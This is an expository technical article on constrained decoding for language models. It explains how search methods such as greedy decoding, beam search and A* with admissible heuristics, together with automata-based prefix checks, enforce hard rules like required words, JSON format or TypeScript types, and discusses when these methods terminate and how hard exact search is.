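# Admissible heuristics and lookahead for enforcing hard rules in language model output

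## Background: text generation as a search problem

Constrained decoding is a family of methods that enforce a stated requirement on a language model's output while the model is generating it. The requirement might be that a sentence contains four given words, or that a reply is valid JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. A hard rule is a requirement stated as a yes-or-no test that every finished output must pass. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, describe large language models as still unreliable at meeting such rules despite substantial advances in training them to follow instructions, though the evidence they cite dates from 2023.

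Much of the work on hard rules borrows from search, an older branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a good route through a very large set of possibilities. Search fits text generation naturally because a language model builds a text through a long series of small choices, and the possible choices form a tree.

### From next-token probabilities to whole texts

A language model takes the text so far and returns a probability for each token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. English words are often single tokens, while words in other languages are split into more. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The tokens generated so far are called the prefix.

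Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the process with the prefix "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the generator picks "all", that token joins the prefix and the model computes new probabilities, giving "the" 0.77 and "your" 0.17. This repeats until the model emits a special end token or the output reaches its token budget, the maximum number of tokens allowed. Models that work left to right in this way, with each choice feeding into the next prediction, are called autoregressive.

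The probability of a longer stretch of text follows by multiplication. The continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a text of n tokens, the general formula is

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar reads "given". Each factor is a number that the model returns at one step. Anyone with access to those numbers can therefore work out the probability of any text at all, including one that the model would almost never write. Scoring a given text is cheap. Finding the text with the best score is the hard part, and that is where search comes in.

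### Cost, and a tree with four texts

Search algorithms usually minimize a sum of costs, whereas finding the most probable text means maximizing a product of token probabilities. Taking negative logarithms converts the second problem into the first, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms and the minus sign turns maximization into minimization. The cost of a token is therefore the negative natural logarithm of its probability given the prefix, and the cost of a text is the sum of its tokens' costs. A token with probability 1 has cost 0, one with probability 0.5 has cost 0.69, one with probability 0.01 has cost 4.61, and one with probability 0 has infinite cost.

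Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *Best-First Beam Search*, use the same quantity with the opposite sign, as a sum of log-probabilities. They point out that exponentiating the sum gives back the original product, so the change of scale does not change the ranking of texts. They also use the fact that no probability exceeds 1, which means that no token has a negative cost and the cost of a prefix never falls as it grows.

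The possible prefixes form a tree. The empty prefix is the root, and each prefix has one branch for every token that could follow it. A finished text is a path from the root to a leaf, and the most likely text is the path whose tokens have the lowest total negative log probability.

A very small tree can show most of the difficulties with hard rules. Its first token is "summer" (probability 0.6) or "winter" (0.4). After "summer" comes "sun" (0.95) or "snow" (0.05), and after "winter" comes "snow" (0.7) or "wind" (0.3). The text then ends with probability 1, so ending it doesn't change the probability of the sequence. The hard rule is that "snow" must appear.

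| Text | Probability | Cost | Contains "snow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| summer sun | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0.511 + 0.051 = 0.562 | no |
| summer snow | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.511 + 2.996 = 3.507 | yes |
| winter snow | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.916 + 0.357 = 1.273 | yes |
| winter wind | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.916 + 1.204 = 2.120 | no |

Of the two valid texts, "winter snow" has probability 0.28 and "summer snow" has 0.03, so the model is more than nine times as likely to write the first. The problem is that "summer" is the more likely first word, and "snow" is rare in that half of the tree.

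In a real tree, a required word may span several tokens. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024), for example, shows "snowing" as two. Real trees are also enormous. The *Beam Search* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and texts only ten words long, which is small for a real application. It has 10⁴⁰ possible sequences, more than any foreseeable computer could evaluate. Each additional token multiplies that number by the size of the vocabulary. A practical method can therefore examine only a tiny part of the tree, and methods differ in which part they choose.

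### Greedy decoding, sampling and beam search

Decoding turns a model's next-token probabilities into text. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) covers methods ranging from greedy decoding and beam search to modern sampling.

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. With the same 10,000-word vocabulary and ten-word texts, it needs only 10⁵ evaluations. On the snow tree it picks "summer", then "sun", which breaks the rule. This happens to be the most likely text in the tree, but greedy decoding is not guaranteed to find the most likely text. If twenty words shared the branch after "summer" equally, each would have probability 0.05, and greedy decoding would return a text with probability 0.03 even though "winter snow" has probability 0.28.

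Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability. Over many runs, each text's frequency approaches its probability, so "snow" would appear in roughly 31 runs out of 100. Many systems remove unlikely tokens before drawing. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold. This improves the average text, but at a threshold of 0.9 it would remove "snow" after "summer" and make the rule impossible to meet on that branch.

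Beam search keeps a fixed number of prefixes, usually written k. At each step it extends each prefix by every possible token, scores the results, keeps the best k and permanently discards the rest. Meister and colleagues describe it as a pruned form of breadth-first search, which explores a tree one level at a time. With k = 1 it is greedy decoding. With k = 2 on the snow tree, it keeps "summer" and "winter" after the first step, then "summer sun" and "winter snow" after the second. It returns "summer sun", which scores higher, even though "winter snow" is valid, because nothing in the scoring favours valid texts.

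Beam search is not guaranteed to find the most probable text, but Meister and colleagues note that it produces better output than exact search in many settings, including machine translation. Probability is only a proxy for quality, so a method that is better at finding the most probable text does not always produce better text.

In their plain form, these procedures do not check the rule. They also rank a prefix only by its probability so far. "Summer" therefore ranks above "winter", and the low probability of "snow" after "summer" has no effect until the next step, when "winter" may already have been discarded.

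### A* search

A* adds an estimate of the remaining cost to the cost so far. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced it for any network of points joined by links that have costs. The paper's running example is finding the shortest route between two cities on a road map. The traveller knows how long the road to each city reached was, and that no road can be shorter than the airline distance between its two ends. Adding the distance covered to the airline distance remaining gives an optimistic estimate for the whole trip through a city, and the algorithm explores the city with the smallest estimate first.

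For text, the distance covered becomes g, the cost of the prefix. The airline distance becomes the heuristic h, which estimates the remaining cost of extending that prefix to a finished, valid text. The algorithm ranks each prefix by f = g + h and proceeds as follows.

1. Put the empty prefix on a list of open prefixes.
2. Take from the list the prefix with the lowest f.
3. If it is a finished text that meets the rule, return it and stop.
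4. Otherwise expand it, which means adding each of its one-token extensions to the list with their own values of f, and go back to step 2.

Only one path leads to each prefix in a tree of prefixes, so the search never needs to correct g, the distance from the start. The 1968 A* algorithm can revisit a node when it finds a shorter path there because it was designed to handle graphs such as road maps, where two routes can lead to the same city.

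The simplest heuristic is h = 0 everywhere, which gives no information about the future. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), who train language models to write proofs with guidance from A\*, note in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* that this choice turns the method into Dijkstra's algorithm (1959), which expands entries strictly in order of cost so far. On the snow tree, it first expands the empty prefix and lists "summer" at 0.511 and "winter" at 0.916. "Summer" has the lower cost, so the search expands it next, adding "summer sun" at 0.562 and "summer snow" at 3.507. The lowest entry is now "summer sun", which is finished but fails the test, so the search drops it and expands "winter". That adds "winter snow" at 1.273 and "winter wind" at 2.120. "Winter snow" is now the lowest entry, and it passes the test, so the search returns it as the answer. Greedy decoding could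 not go back to "winter" because it discarded that prefix when it chose "summer".

Now suppose the heuristic were perfect. The most probable valid ending has a negative log probability of 2.996 after "summer" and 0.357 after "winter", so f is 3.507 for "summer" and 1.273 for "winter". The search goes to "winter" and then to "winter snow", and never expands "summer". A better heuristic lets the search skip more of the tree, but Hart and colleagues warned that computing it could take more work than the expansions it avoids.

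Meister and colleagues describe beam search and A* as one algorithm with four settings: the order in which it expands prefixes, the stopping condition, the maximum number of prefixes of each length it may expand, and the heuristic. Beam search expands shorter prefixes first, up to k of each length. A* expands the best-scoring prefix first, with no cap and a heuristic added to the score. Without the cap, A* may explore the entire tree in the worst case, which is infeasible for ordinary text. Text decoders that borrow from A* therefore tend to keep a cap. For example, *NeuroLogic A*esque Decoding* (2021) adds lookahead estimates to a beam search.

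### Admissible, consistent, complete

A heuristic h is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost, which is the lowest cost of any valid completion. The airline distance on a road map is admissible because it is never longer than the road distance. On the snow tree, an admissible h can be at most 1.273 at the empty prefix, 2.996 at "summer" and 0.357 at "winter". Zero is always admissible. The finished text "summer sun" has no valid completion, so its true remaining cost is infinite and an admissible heuristic can assign it any value, including infinity.

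Hart and colleagues instead used "admissible" to describe an algorithm that is certain to find a lowest-cost path. Their first theorem was that A* has this property whenever h never exceeds the true remaining cost. Later writers, including Meister and colleagues, apply the word to the heuristic itself, which is now the common usage. The 1968 theorem also assumes that every link has a cost of at least some fixed positive amount. Text generation does not always satisfy this assumption, because a token to which the model gives probability 1 has zero cost. The final step of every path in the snow tree has probability 1.

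A consistent heuristic never falls, from one step to the next, by more than the cost of that step. In symbols, for a prefix x and an extension y,

h(x) ≤ cost of the step from x to y + h(y)

which is the same as requiring that f never decreases along a path. To see how a heuristic can be admissible and still break this condition, set h to 1.2 at the empty prefix and to 0 everywhere else. No value overestimates. But the step to "winter" costs only 0.916 while h drops by 1.2, so f falls from 1.2 to 0.916. The first estimate had already excluded any valid text cheaper than 1.2, and the second one throws that information away. In the other direction there is no such gap: a consistent heuristic is also admissible, as Opedal and colleagues state, provided it equals zero at the goal.

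Hart and colleagues expected consistency to hold when the estimate is calculated the same way throughout the problem, and to fail when it depends on something extraneous, such as a random number, or when the calculation is more elaborate at some points than at others. Both problems can easily arise with a language model, where a natural way to estimate the future is to generate a few possible continuations at random and examine them.

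A search procedure as a whole is complete if it finds a valid output whenever one exists. Any valid output counts, so a search that returned "summer snow", with probability 0.03, would meet this requirement just as one that returned "winter snow" would. Greedy decoding followed by a test of the result is not complete. It produces "summer sun", the test rejects it, and the procedure stops even though the tree contains two valid texts.

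Some decoders have achieved perfect scores on hard rules. With the decoder that Zhang and colleagues built, 100.0% of outputs contained their required words, and with those of Dang and colleagues, 100.0% of function calls were in the required JSON form. Yet Tu, Yavuz and colleagues (2024) write in *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation* that even much larger models offer "no guarantee of complete prevention" of undesired behaviour. This raises the question of what a search can guarantee about a model's text, and under what conditions.

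## Choosing the guarantee: validity, likelihood or termination

A decoder can offer three guarantees about a hard rule. Validity means that every text it returns satisfies the rule. Likelihood means that any text it returns is the most probable valid text. Completeness, as defined above, means that it terminates with a valid text whenever one exists. Likelihood implies validity, but otherwise a decoder can have one of these properties without the others.

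### Validity comes from the final test

Guaranteeing validity requires only a correct test. The decoder runs it on each finished text and returns only those that pass. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the text was generated, so a greedy decoder or an A* search with a nonsensical heuristic can offer it as well as any other method.

The weakness of this guarantee is that a program that never returns anything also satisfies it. On the snow tree, greedy decoding followed by a test never returns anything. Drawing whole texts at random until one passes would work better there, because 31% of draws contain "snow" and the average wait is just over three draws. But if only one text in a million meets the rule, the average wait is a million draws.

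### Likelihood comes from the heuristic

With h = 0, A* searched the snow tree and returned "winter snow", the lowest-cost valid text, with a cost of 1.273. If we set h to 3 at "winter" and leave it at 0 everywhere else, the heuristic is not admissible, because the lowest-cost valid ending after "winter" has a cost of only 0.357. The search then goes as follows.

1. Expanding the empty prefix puts "summer" on the list at 0.511 and "winter" at 0.916 + 3 = 3.916.
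2. Expanding "summer" adds "summer sun" at 0.562 and "summer snow" at 3.507.
3. "Summer sun" comes off the list next and fails the test.
4. "Summer snow" is now the lowest entry. It passes, and the search returns it.

The answer is still valid because the test ran as before, but its probability is 0.03, about a ninth of the 0.28 for "winter snow".

An admissible heuristic rules this out. Let T be the valid text with the lowest cost, C. Until the search returns T, the open list always contains a prefix of T, because expanding one prefix adds the next. At that prefix, f is the cost so far plus an estimate no higher than the true remaining cost, so f is at most C. A valid text with a higher cost has f equal to its full cost, which is above C, so the search cannot take it off the list before T. In the run above, the overestimate put "winter" behind "summer snow" when it should have been ahead.

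The same reasoning limits the loss in likelihood when h overestimates. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost by more than δ, the returned text has cost at most C + δ, so the best text is at most e^δ times as likely as the returned one. Here δ is 2.643, which gives a factor of about 14.

A bound on the ratio of costs is less useful for text. A common way to speed up A* is to multiply an admissible heuristic by a weight above 1, say 2, and accept an answer whose cost is up to twice the minimum. That may be tolerable for a route on a road map, but doubling the cost of a text squares its probability. The search could return a text with probability 0.08 when the best has probability 0.28, or one with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ when the best has probability 10⁻²⁰.

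When the cost is negative log-probability, no token has a negative cost, so h = 0 is admissible for any model and any rule. The likelihood guarantee therefore doesn't require designing a heuristic, but a search with h = 0 has no guidance.

Infinite estimates need more care than finite ones. In a finite tree, a finite overestimate only delays a prefix, and the search still reaches it if every prefix ranked ahead of it fails. An infinite estimate removes the prefix from the search. This is harmless and useful when the prefix has no valid completion, which a prefix check can identify. Giving "winter" an infinite estimate by mistake would lose the best text, and giving "summer" one as well would leave the search with nothing to return.

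### Scores that divide by length

Every extra token adds cost, so ranking by total cost favours short texts. Many decoders compensate with length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. The argument for h = 0 then no longer holds, because the average cost can fall as a text grows. Counting words only, "winter" has an average cost of 0.916 and "winter snow" has 0.637. If the list also held a finished valid text with an average of 0.7, a search ordered by average cost would return that text before extending "winter" to "winter snow", which scores better.

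Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) ran into this problem with an exact search for machine translation in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. They solved it by keeping a separate best score for each length. Dividing by length doesn't change the ranking of texts of the same length, so the usual reasoning applies within each length. The program then compares the best text of each length at the end.

Meister and colleagues handle such scores by changing the stopping rule. Their search stops only when no open prefix could score better than the best finished text, even with the largest gain the scoring formula allows. For example, with a limit of N tokens, a prefix whose total negative log-probability is g can finish with an average no lower than g/N. Both repairs need a maximum length, unlike the original argument.

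### Consistency matters when paths can merge

Textbooks often require a consistent heuristic, which is stricter than requiring an admissible one. According to *Heuristic search* (Lathrop, 2019), A* finds the optimum with an admissible heuristic on a tree and with a consistent one on a graph. The requirements differ because a graph can have several routes to the same point, and many programs save time by not expanding a point twice.

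The University of Washington's *CSE 473 Informed Search* (2023) gives a small example. One route from S to G runs through A and C and costs 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. The other runs through B and C and costs 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The heuristic h is 4 at A and 1 at B and C, and none of these values is an overestimate. A then has f = 5 and B has f = 2, so the search expands B and reaches C at a cost of 3. C has f = 4, still below A, so the search expands C next and marks it as done. When it later expands A, it discards the cheaper path to C because C is already marked as done, and it returns the route that costs 6. The heuristic is inconsistent because it drops by 3 between A and C, while the link between them costs only 1.

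Two text prefixes can merge in this way only if every continuation has the same probability after both. If a model's predictions depend only on the previous word, "summer snow" and "winter snow" meet this condition because both end in "snow". *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) contrasts such models, which summarise the past in a limited number of states, with general autoregressive models, whose next-token probabilities may depend on the entire prefix. Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, belong to the general class. Their prefixes form a tree, so A* needs only an admissible heuristic. The inconsistent heuristic from the previous section, with 1.2 at the empty prefix and 0 elsewhere, still leads A* to "winter snow".

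This has both benefits and drawbacks. Merging also makes exact search fast in the simpler models, where a program can solve each state once and reuse the answer.

### Best-first beam search

Beam search gives up the likelihood guarantee by discarding prefixes. It normally processes all k prefixes of one length before moving to the next, however poor some of them are. Meister and colleagues tried to speed this up with some of A*'s logic. Their best-first version always expands the best-scoring prefix of any length, and allows at most k expansions at each length.

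The method relies on a condition they call monotonicity, which requires that adding a token never improves a prefix's score:

score(prefix) ≥ score(prefix + next token)

Log-probability satisfies this, which allows two shortcuts. Once the search has expanded k prefixes of some length, it can drop all shorter prefixes still waiting, because their descendants would fall outside the best k. It can also stop at the first finished text to come off the list, because ordinary beam search would have ranked that text top.

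Meister and colleagues prove that their method returns the same k texts as ordinary beam search and never expands more prefixes. They do not prove that the result is the most probable text overall, since the cap of k remains. The proof also covers only h = 0. Adding a heuristic, even an admissible one, changes which prefixes fill the k places and can push out one that ordinary beam search would have kept. An admissible heuristic therefore loses its guarantee once a beam limits the search.

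They measured the saving in calls to the model, which took more than 99% of the running time. The table gives the average number of calls per sentence for German-to-English translation and the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. Both methods have the same BLEU score because they produce the same outputs.

| Beam size k | Calls, ordinary beam search | Calls, best-first | BLEU |
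|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 115 | 93 | 35.6 |
| 10 | 229 | 169 | 35.4 |
| 100 | 2,286 | 1,275 | 34.7 |
| 500 | 9,770 | 1,168 | 7.9 |

At the small beam sizes people use in practice, best-first search saves a fifth to a quarter of the calls. The saving is eightfold at k = 500, but the translations at that size are nearly worthless. The search makes fewer calls at k = 500 than at k = 100, probably because with the wider beam it quickly finds a very short text with a high probability and stops. It also needs more memory, since it may have to keep prefixes of many lengths at once.

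For a hard rule, the cap matters more than the speed. Suppose the best-first search tests each finished text and continues if it fails. With k = 1 on the snow tree, the search expands "summer" and finishes "summer sun". It has then reached its limit of one text at each length, so it can't expand "winter", which is still on the list. With k = 2 it goes on to "winter" and returns "winter snow". Whether a given k is large enough depends on the model and the rule, and cannot be determined from the proof of equivalence.

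### How A* can run forever

A* without a cap never discards a prefix, so it will eventually find a valid text in a finite tree if one exists, but in an infinite tree it can keep extending a single branch forever.

The 1968 proof assumed a minimum step cost, which makes the total cost of an endless path infinite. Without that minimum, step costs can shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. For example, a branch's first token could have probability 1/2, its second 3/4, its third 7/8, and its t-th 1 − 2^(−t). The probability of the prefix falls to 0.5, 0.375, 0.328 and 0.308, but it never drops below about 0.289, so the branch's total cost never exceeds about 1.242.

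If another branch of the same tree contains "winter snow", with its probability of 0.28 and cost of 1.273, A* with h = 0 never returns it, although it is valid, finished and on the list. The search always takes the lowest-cost entry, and the next prefix on the endless branch always has a lower cost. The heuristic is still admissible, and the likelihood guarantee holds only in the empty sense that the search never returns anything worse. A length limit solves the problem, because the branch then runs out and the search takes "winter snow" next.

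Networks with this defect exist, at least in theory. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, call a model tight if it ends its text with probability 1. They construct a model that is not tight, using a small recurrent network, an older type of language model that reads one token at a time and updates an internal state. Its only tokens are "a" and the end token, and after t tokens it ends with probability 1/(e^t + 1). Its finite texts have total probability 0.702, and the remaining 0.298 belongs to an endless string of a's. If the rule is that the output must contain at least one "a", the best valid text is "a" itself, with probability 0.134. That is less than 0.298, so A* with h = 0 would add a's forever.

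Du and colleagues also prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. Its internal values stay within fixed limits however long the text is, so the probability of the end token always stays above some positive floor. Every other token's probability is therefore below 1 by at least that floor, which restores the minimum step cost that A* needs. The search will finish if a valid text exists, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of when. With a floor of one in ten thousand, an endless branch could have a lower total cost than "winter snow" for about 12,700 tokens.

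Enforcing a rule can also remove this protection. A decoder that requires balanced brackets must block the end token while any bracket is open. If the model opens a new bracket with probability 0.6 and closes one with probability 0.4 at each step, random sampling from a text with one open bracket has a one-in-three chance of never closing them all and so running forever, even though the underlying transformer is tight.

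A length limit also lets a search stop when no valid text exists. The search eventually runs out of candidates and can report that no valid text fits within the limit. Without a limit, it would keep going because it could not establish that no valid text exists. The limit does not ensure that a decoder uses its tokens well, which is the problem of the token budget.

### Decoders that leave out the end token

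Ordinary decoders such as greedy decoding, beam search and nucleus sampling can run forever because they consider only the top-ranked tokens at each step, and the end token may never be among them. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that this can happen even when sampling from all the tokens is certain to stop. Their proof constructs a network in which the end token always has some probability but always ranks last, so any method that leaves out the lowest-ranked token never picks it.

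"Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding" uses two terms differently from the search literature. It calls a decoder consistent if the decoder stops with probability 1 whenever the model does, which is unrelated to the consistency of a heuristic. It calls a decoder incomplete if the decoder ignores part of the vocabulary, which is a narrower idea than incomplete search.

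Welleck and colleagues also tested trained models for this problem. With a simple recurrent network, greedy decoding had not stopped after 1,500 tokens in 12.35% of cases, although every training text was less than a tenth as long. Beam search reduced this to 1.38% with a beam of two and 0.25% with a beam of four, while sampling from the full vocabulary always stopped. With the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a transformer, greedy decoding reached a 500-token limit in 37.91% of cases. These rates come from small models of that period and are weak evidence of how often a current one would fail to stop. However, the mechanism depends on the decoder and could affect any model.

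Researchers have tried two repairs for endless outputs. One keeps the end token among the candidates at every step, so that a sampler always has some chance of stopping. The other changes the model so that its end probability rises steadily. In GPT-2, the second repair eliminated endless outputs but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 20.92 to 27.25. Neither repair accounts for hard rules, so a decoder that is sure to stop may still produce invalid text.

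### The cost of an exact answer

Even with a length limit, finding the most likely text can take an impractical amount of computation. Pachet and Roy show why with a model built around satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values to a formula's m true-or-false variables makes the formula true.

The model writes an assignment to the formula's m variables as m binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the assignment makes the formula true, the model ends the text. Otherwise, it adds one of two equally likely filler tokens and then ends. Each text with a satisfying assignment therefore has probability 2^(−m), and every other text has half that. With three variables, the two values are 0.125 and 0.0625. Finding the most probable text therefore shows whether the formula can be satisfied, because that text contains a filler token only if no assignment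 makes the formula true.

Each next-token probability in this model is quick to calculate, because checking one assignment is easy. But finding the best text is at least as hard as SAT, so it is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Unless P = NP, no method runs in polynomial time in the worst case, though this does not show that the time must grow exponentially.

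Pachet and Roy extend the argument to a very simple hard rule: each of the first m positions must hold a digit, and the end token must come immediately after. In their model, a text that meets this rule has a probability above zero only if it is a satisfying assignment. Finding any valid text with nonzero probability, let alone the best one, is therefore as hard as finding a satisfying assignment.

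That second result depends on probabilities of exactly zero, which standard neural models do not produce. Welleck and colleagues note that such a model gives every finite text some positive probability. A program can therefore meet the position rule by writing m zeros and stopping, just as it can meet the snow rule by writing "snow". For these models, finding some valid text is only as hard as satisfying the rule, and the computationally demanding part is finding a probable one.

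The computation remains hard even when all probabilities are positive. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such a recurrent network gives some text more than a given probability, if the network may also give probability to texts that never end. Their proof builds a network that simulates an arbitrary computer program and gives some text a probability above 0.12 only if the program eventually halts.

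If the network puts all its probability on finite texts, a simple program can answer the question. It lists texts one by one and adds up their probabilities. Once the total passes 0.72, no unlisted text can have a probability of 0.28 or more, because less than that remains. Chen and colleagues also proved that the length of the best text may exceed any computable function of the network's size. With a reasonable limit on length, the problem becomes NP-complete, and even getting arbitrarily close to the optimum is infeasible in general unless P = NP.

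The difficulty of a particular case depends largely on the probability of the answer. Suppose the best valid text has probability p. A* with an admissible heuristic expands only prefixes that are at least that probable, and there can be at most 1/p of them at any one length, because their probabilities sum to no more than 1. This limits the search to three prefixes of each length for "winter snow", but for a paragraph with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ the limit is 10⁴⁰, which is too large to be useful.

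### When the likeliest text is empty

Stahlberg and Byrne showed that exact search is sometimes feasible despite its worst case. They ran beam search to get a reasonably good translation, then searched the tree depth-first, following one branch as far as possible before backing up. They abandoned any prefix whose probability fell below that of the best finished translation so far. Since extra tokens can only lower the probability, this never discards the best translation. The method was too slow for practical use, but it found the most probable translation for all 2,169 sentences of an English-to-German test set.

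The most probable translation was the empty text for 51.8% of the sentences. Exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, against 30.3 for a beam of ten, which missed the most probable text more than half the time. A larger model did better, but its most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. Requiring each translation to be at least a quarter as long as its source did not solve the problem, because many of the results were only slightly longer than the minimum. On a subset of the sentences, with each translation fixed to the length of the human one, exact search scored 37.9 and a beam of ten scored 37.0.

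Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found the same pattern in larger models. The most likely reply from LLaMA-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions with such training. The drop suggests that this training helps a good deal. All three models are old and small by current standards.

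But better training may not remove the problem entirely. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper. Even a perfect model must divide its probability among them, so each one gets almost none. If the training data also contain ten bad outputs, and together these turn up more often than about 8 times in 10³⁰, each bad output is more probable than any single good abstract. An exact search would then return a bad output every time, even though sampling would almost never produce one.

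A hard rule can help here by excluding the bad outputs. When Yoshida and colleagues required a specific length, the most likely texts from a translation model and a story model were nearly always fluent, as long as that length was sufficient. But the rule has to exclude the right outputs. A rule that the reply must contain "snow" excludes an empty reply but still allows the one-word reply "snow".

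Excluding short texts also makes exact search slower. If the empty text is allowed and has a fairly high probability, the search can abandon most branches early. Without it, the best finished text is less probable, so the search has to follow each branch further. Yoshida and colleagues were able to run exact search at fixed lengths of up to 12 tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne stopped the search on any sentence that took more than a day, and their length-constrained runs covered only part of their test set.

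For these reasons, some recent decoders guarantee a valid result but only aim for a likely one. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice for grammar rules such as those of JSON, citing Pachet and Roy's hardness result. It proves that every output its decoder returns obeys the grammar, and that the decoder returns one whenever its estimate of the tokens needed fits within the token budget. The paper says the decoder is not "search-complete", meaning that it does not explore every valid text. In the sense used here, the decoder is complete except when a valid text would fit the budget but the estimate exceeds it.

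## Writing the rule so that unfinished text can be tested

A test of finished texts guarantees validity, but it comes too late to guide a search. While a decoder is still adding tokens, it has to test whether the current prefix can become a valid text. Ordinary checkers don't do this. For example, a JSON validator rejects `{"city": "Par` because the closing quote and brace are missing, although adding `is"}` would make it valid.

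A prefix check tests whether some continuation of a prefix would meet the rule. The check is harder to build for some rules than for others. A small table is enough for a forbidden word, but type safety in a programming language requires a separate search.

### Finite automata for required and forbidden words

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text one symbol at a time. A table gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. The automaton accepts the text if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol.

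For the rule "must contain snow", an automaton that reads whole words needs two states, "not seen yet" and "seen". It starts in the first, moves to the second when it reads "snow", and stays there. Only "seen" is accepting. An automaton that reads characters needs five states, which record how many letters of "snow" the text ends with, from zero to four. After "sno", a "w" completes the word, an "s" leads back to the one-letter state, and any other character leads back to the zero-letter state.

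The automaton for "must not contain bad" works the same way, except that completing the word is fatal.

| State | reads "b" | reads "a" | reads "d" | reads anything else | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | ends in "b" | start | start | start | yes |
| ends in "b" | ends in "b" | ends in "ba" | start | start | yes |
| ends in "ba" | ends in "b" | start | dead | start | yes |
| dead | dead | dead | dead | dead | no |

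This version also forbids "badge". To forbid only the whole word, the automaton has to check the characters on either side of it, which takes a few more states.

To turn an automaton into a prefix check, a program first works backwards from the accepting states, once and in advance, and marks every state that has a path to an accepting one. The check then runs the automaton on the prefix and accepts if it ends in a marked state. The check is always right if texts can be any length.

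The check for the "bad" rule rejects a prefix as soon as the word appears. Under the "snow" rule, every state has a path to "seen", so the check accepts every prefix, however unlikely the word has become. It can only stop the model from ending the text before "snow" appears.

### Why ten required words need 1,024 states

An automaton that requires several words in any order must track which ones have already appeared. *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a caption that must contain "chair" or "chairs" and also "desk" or "table". Its automaton has four states: neither requirement met, only the first, only the second, and both. Allowing alternative words for a requirement adds no states, but each new requirement doubles the number, so n requirements need 2ⁿ states. Four requirements need 16 states,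 and ten need 1,024.

Any automaton that checks for n required words in any order needs at least 2ⁿ states, one for each set of required words that a prefix might contain. If two prefixes contain different sets, then some word, say "snow", appears in only one of them. Adding every other required word to both makes the prefix with "snow" valid but leaves the other invalid, so the automaton must have been in different states before the addition. If the words had to appear in a fixed order, n + 1 states would be enough.

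The number of states matters less for a prefix check than for some search methods. A program can store the current state of a ten-word rule in ten bits, one for each word, without writing out the full table. But Anderson and colleagues keep a separate beam for every state, so with their beam size of five, ten words would mean up to 5,120 prefixes at each step. They found that four requirements were enough for captions.

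Phrases and combined rules require more states. The captioning system in *nocaps* (2018) uses eight states for three single words, and each two-word phrase adds four more because the phrase can be half finished with any combination of the other two requirements met. An automaton that enforces two rules at once has to track a state for each, so the sizes multiply. The five-state "snow" automaton and the four-state "bad" automaton combine into one with up to 20 states. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026), which applies constrained decoding to robot plans, identifies this multiplication as the bottleneck for combined rules.

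### Nested formats and program types

A finite automaton cannot check brackets that may be nested to unlimited depth, because it would need a new state for each level. A pushdown automaton adds a stack, a list that the machine changes only at one end. When it reads an opening bracket, it puts a marker on the stack, and when it reads a closing bracket, it removes the matching marker. After `{"days": [1, 2` the stack holds a curly bracket with a square one on top, so `]` can come next but `}` cannot. Koo, Liu and He (2024) note in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* that deterministic pushdown automata, which never have a choice of moves, cover the syntax of most programming languages.

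Other rules depend on context that a grammar does not record. TypeScript, for example, gives every value a type, such as number or string, and its compiler rejects programs that use a value where its type doesn't fit. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript code from the models they tested were type errors. Only 6% were syntax errors, so a perfect grammar check would have prevented few of the compilation errors.

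One example from Mündler and colleagues is the unfinished call `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` expects a string and `num` is a number, so an ordinary type checker would report an error. But the model could still write `.toString()`, which converts the number to a string. Their prefix check finds such repairs by searching a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From "number", the member `toString` leads to "function that returns a string", and calling that function leads to "string". The check therefore accepts `.toString()` and rejects `, 10)`, which would end the argument while it was still a number.

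In tests on models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, this cut compilation errors by more than half. The share of programs that did what the task asked rose by only a relative 3.5% to 5.5% when the models wrote or translated code, because a program can have correct types and still compute the wrong thing.

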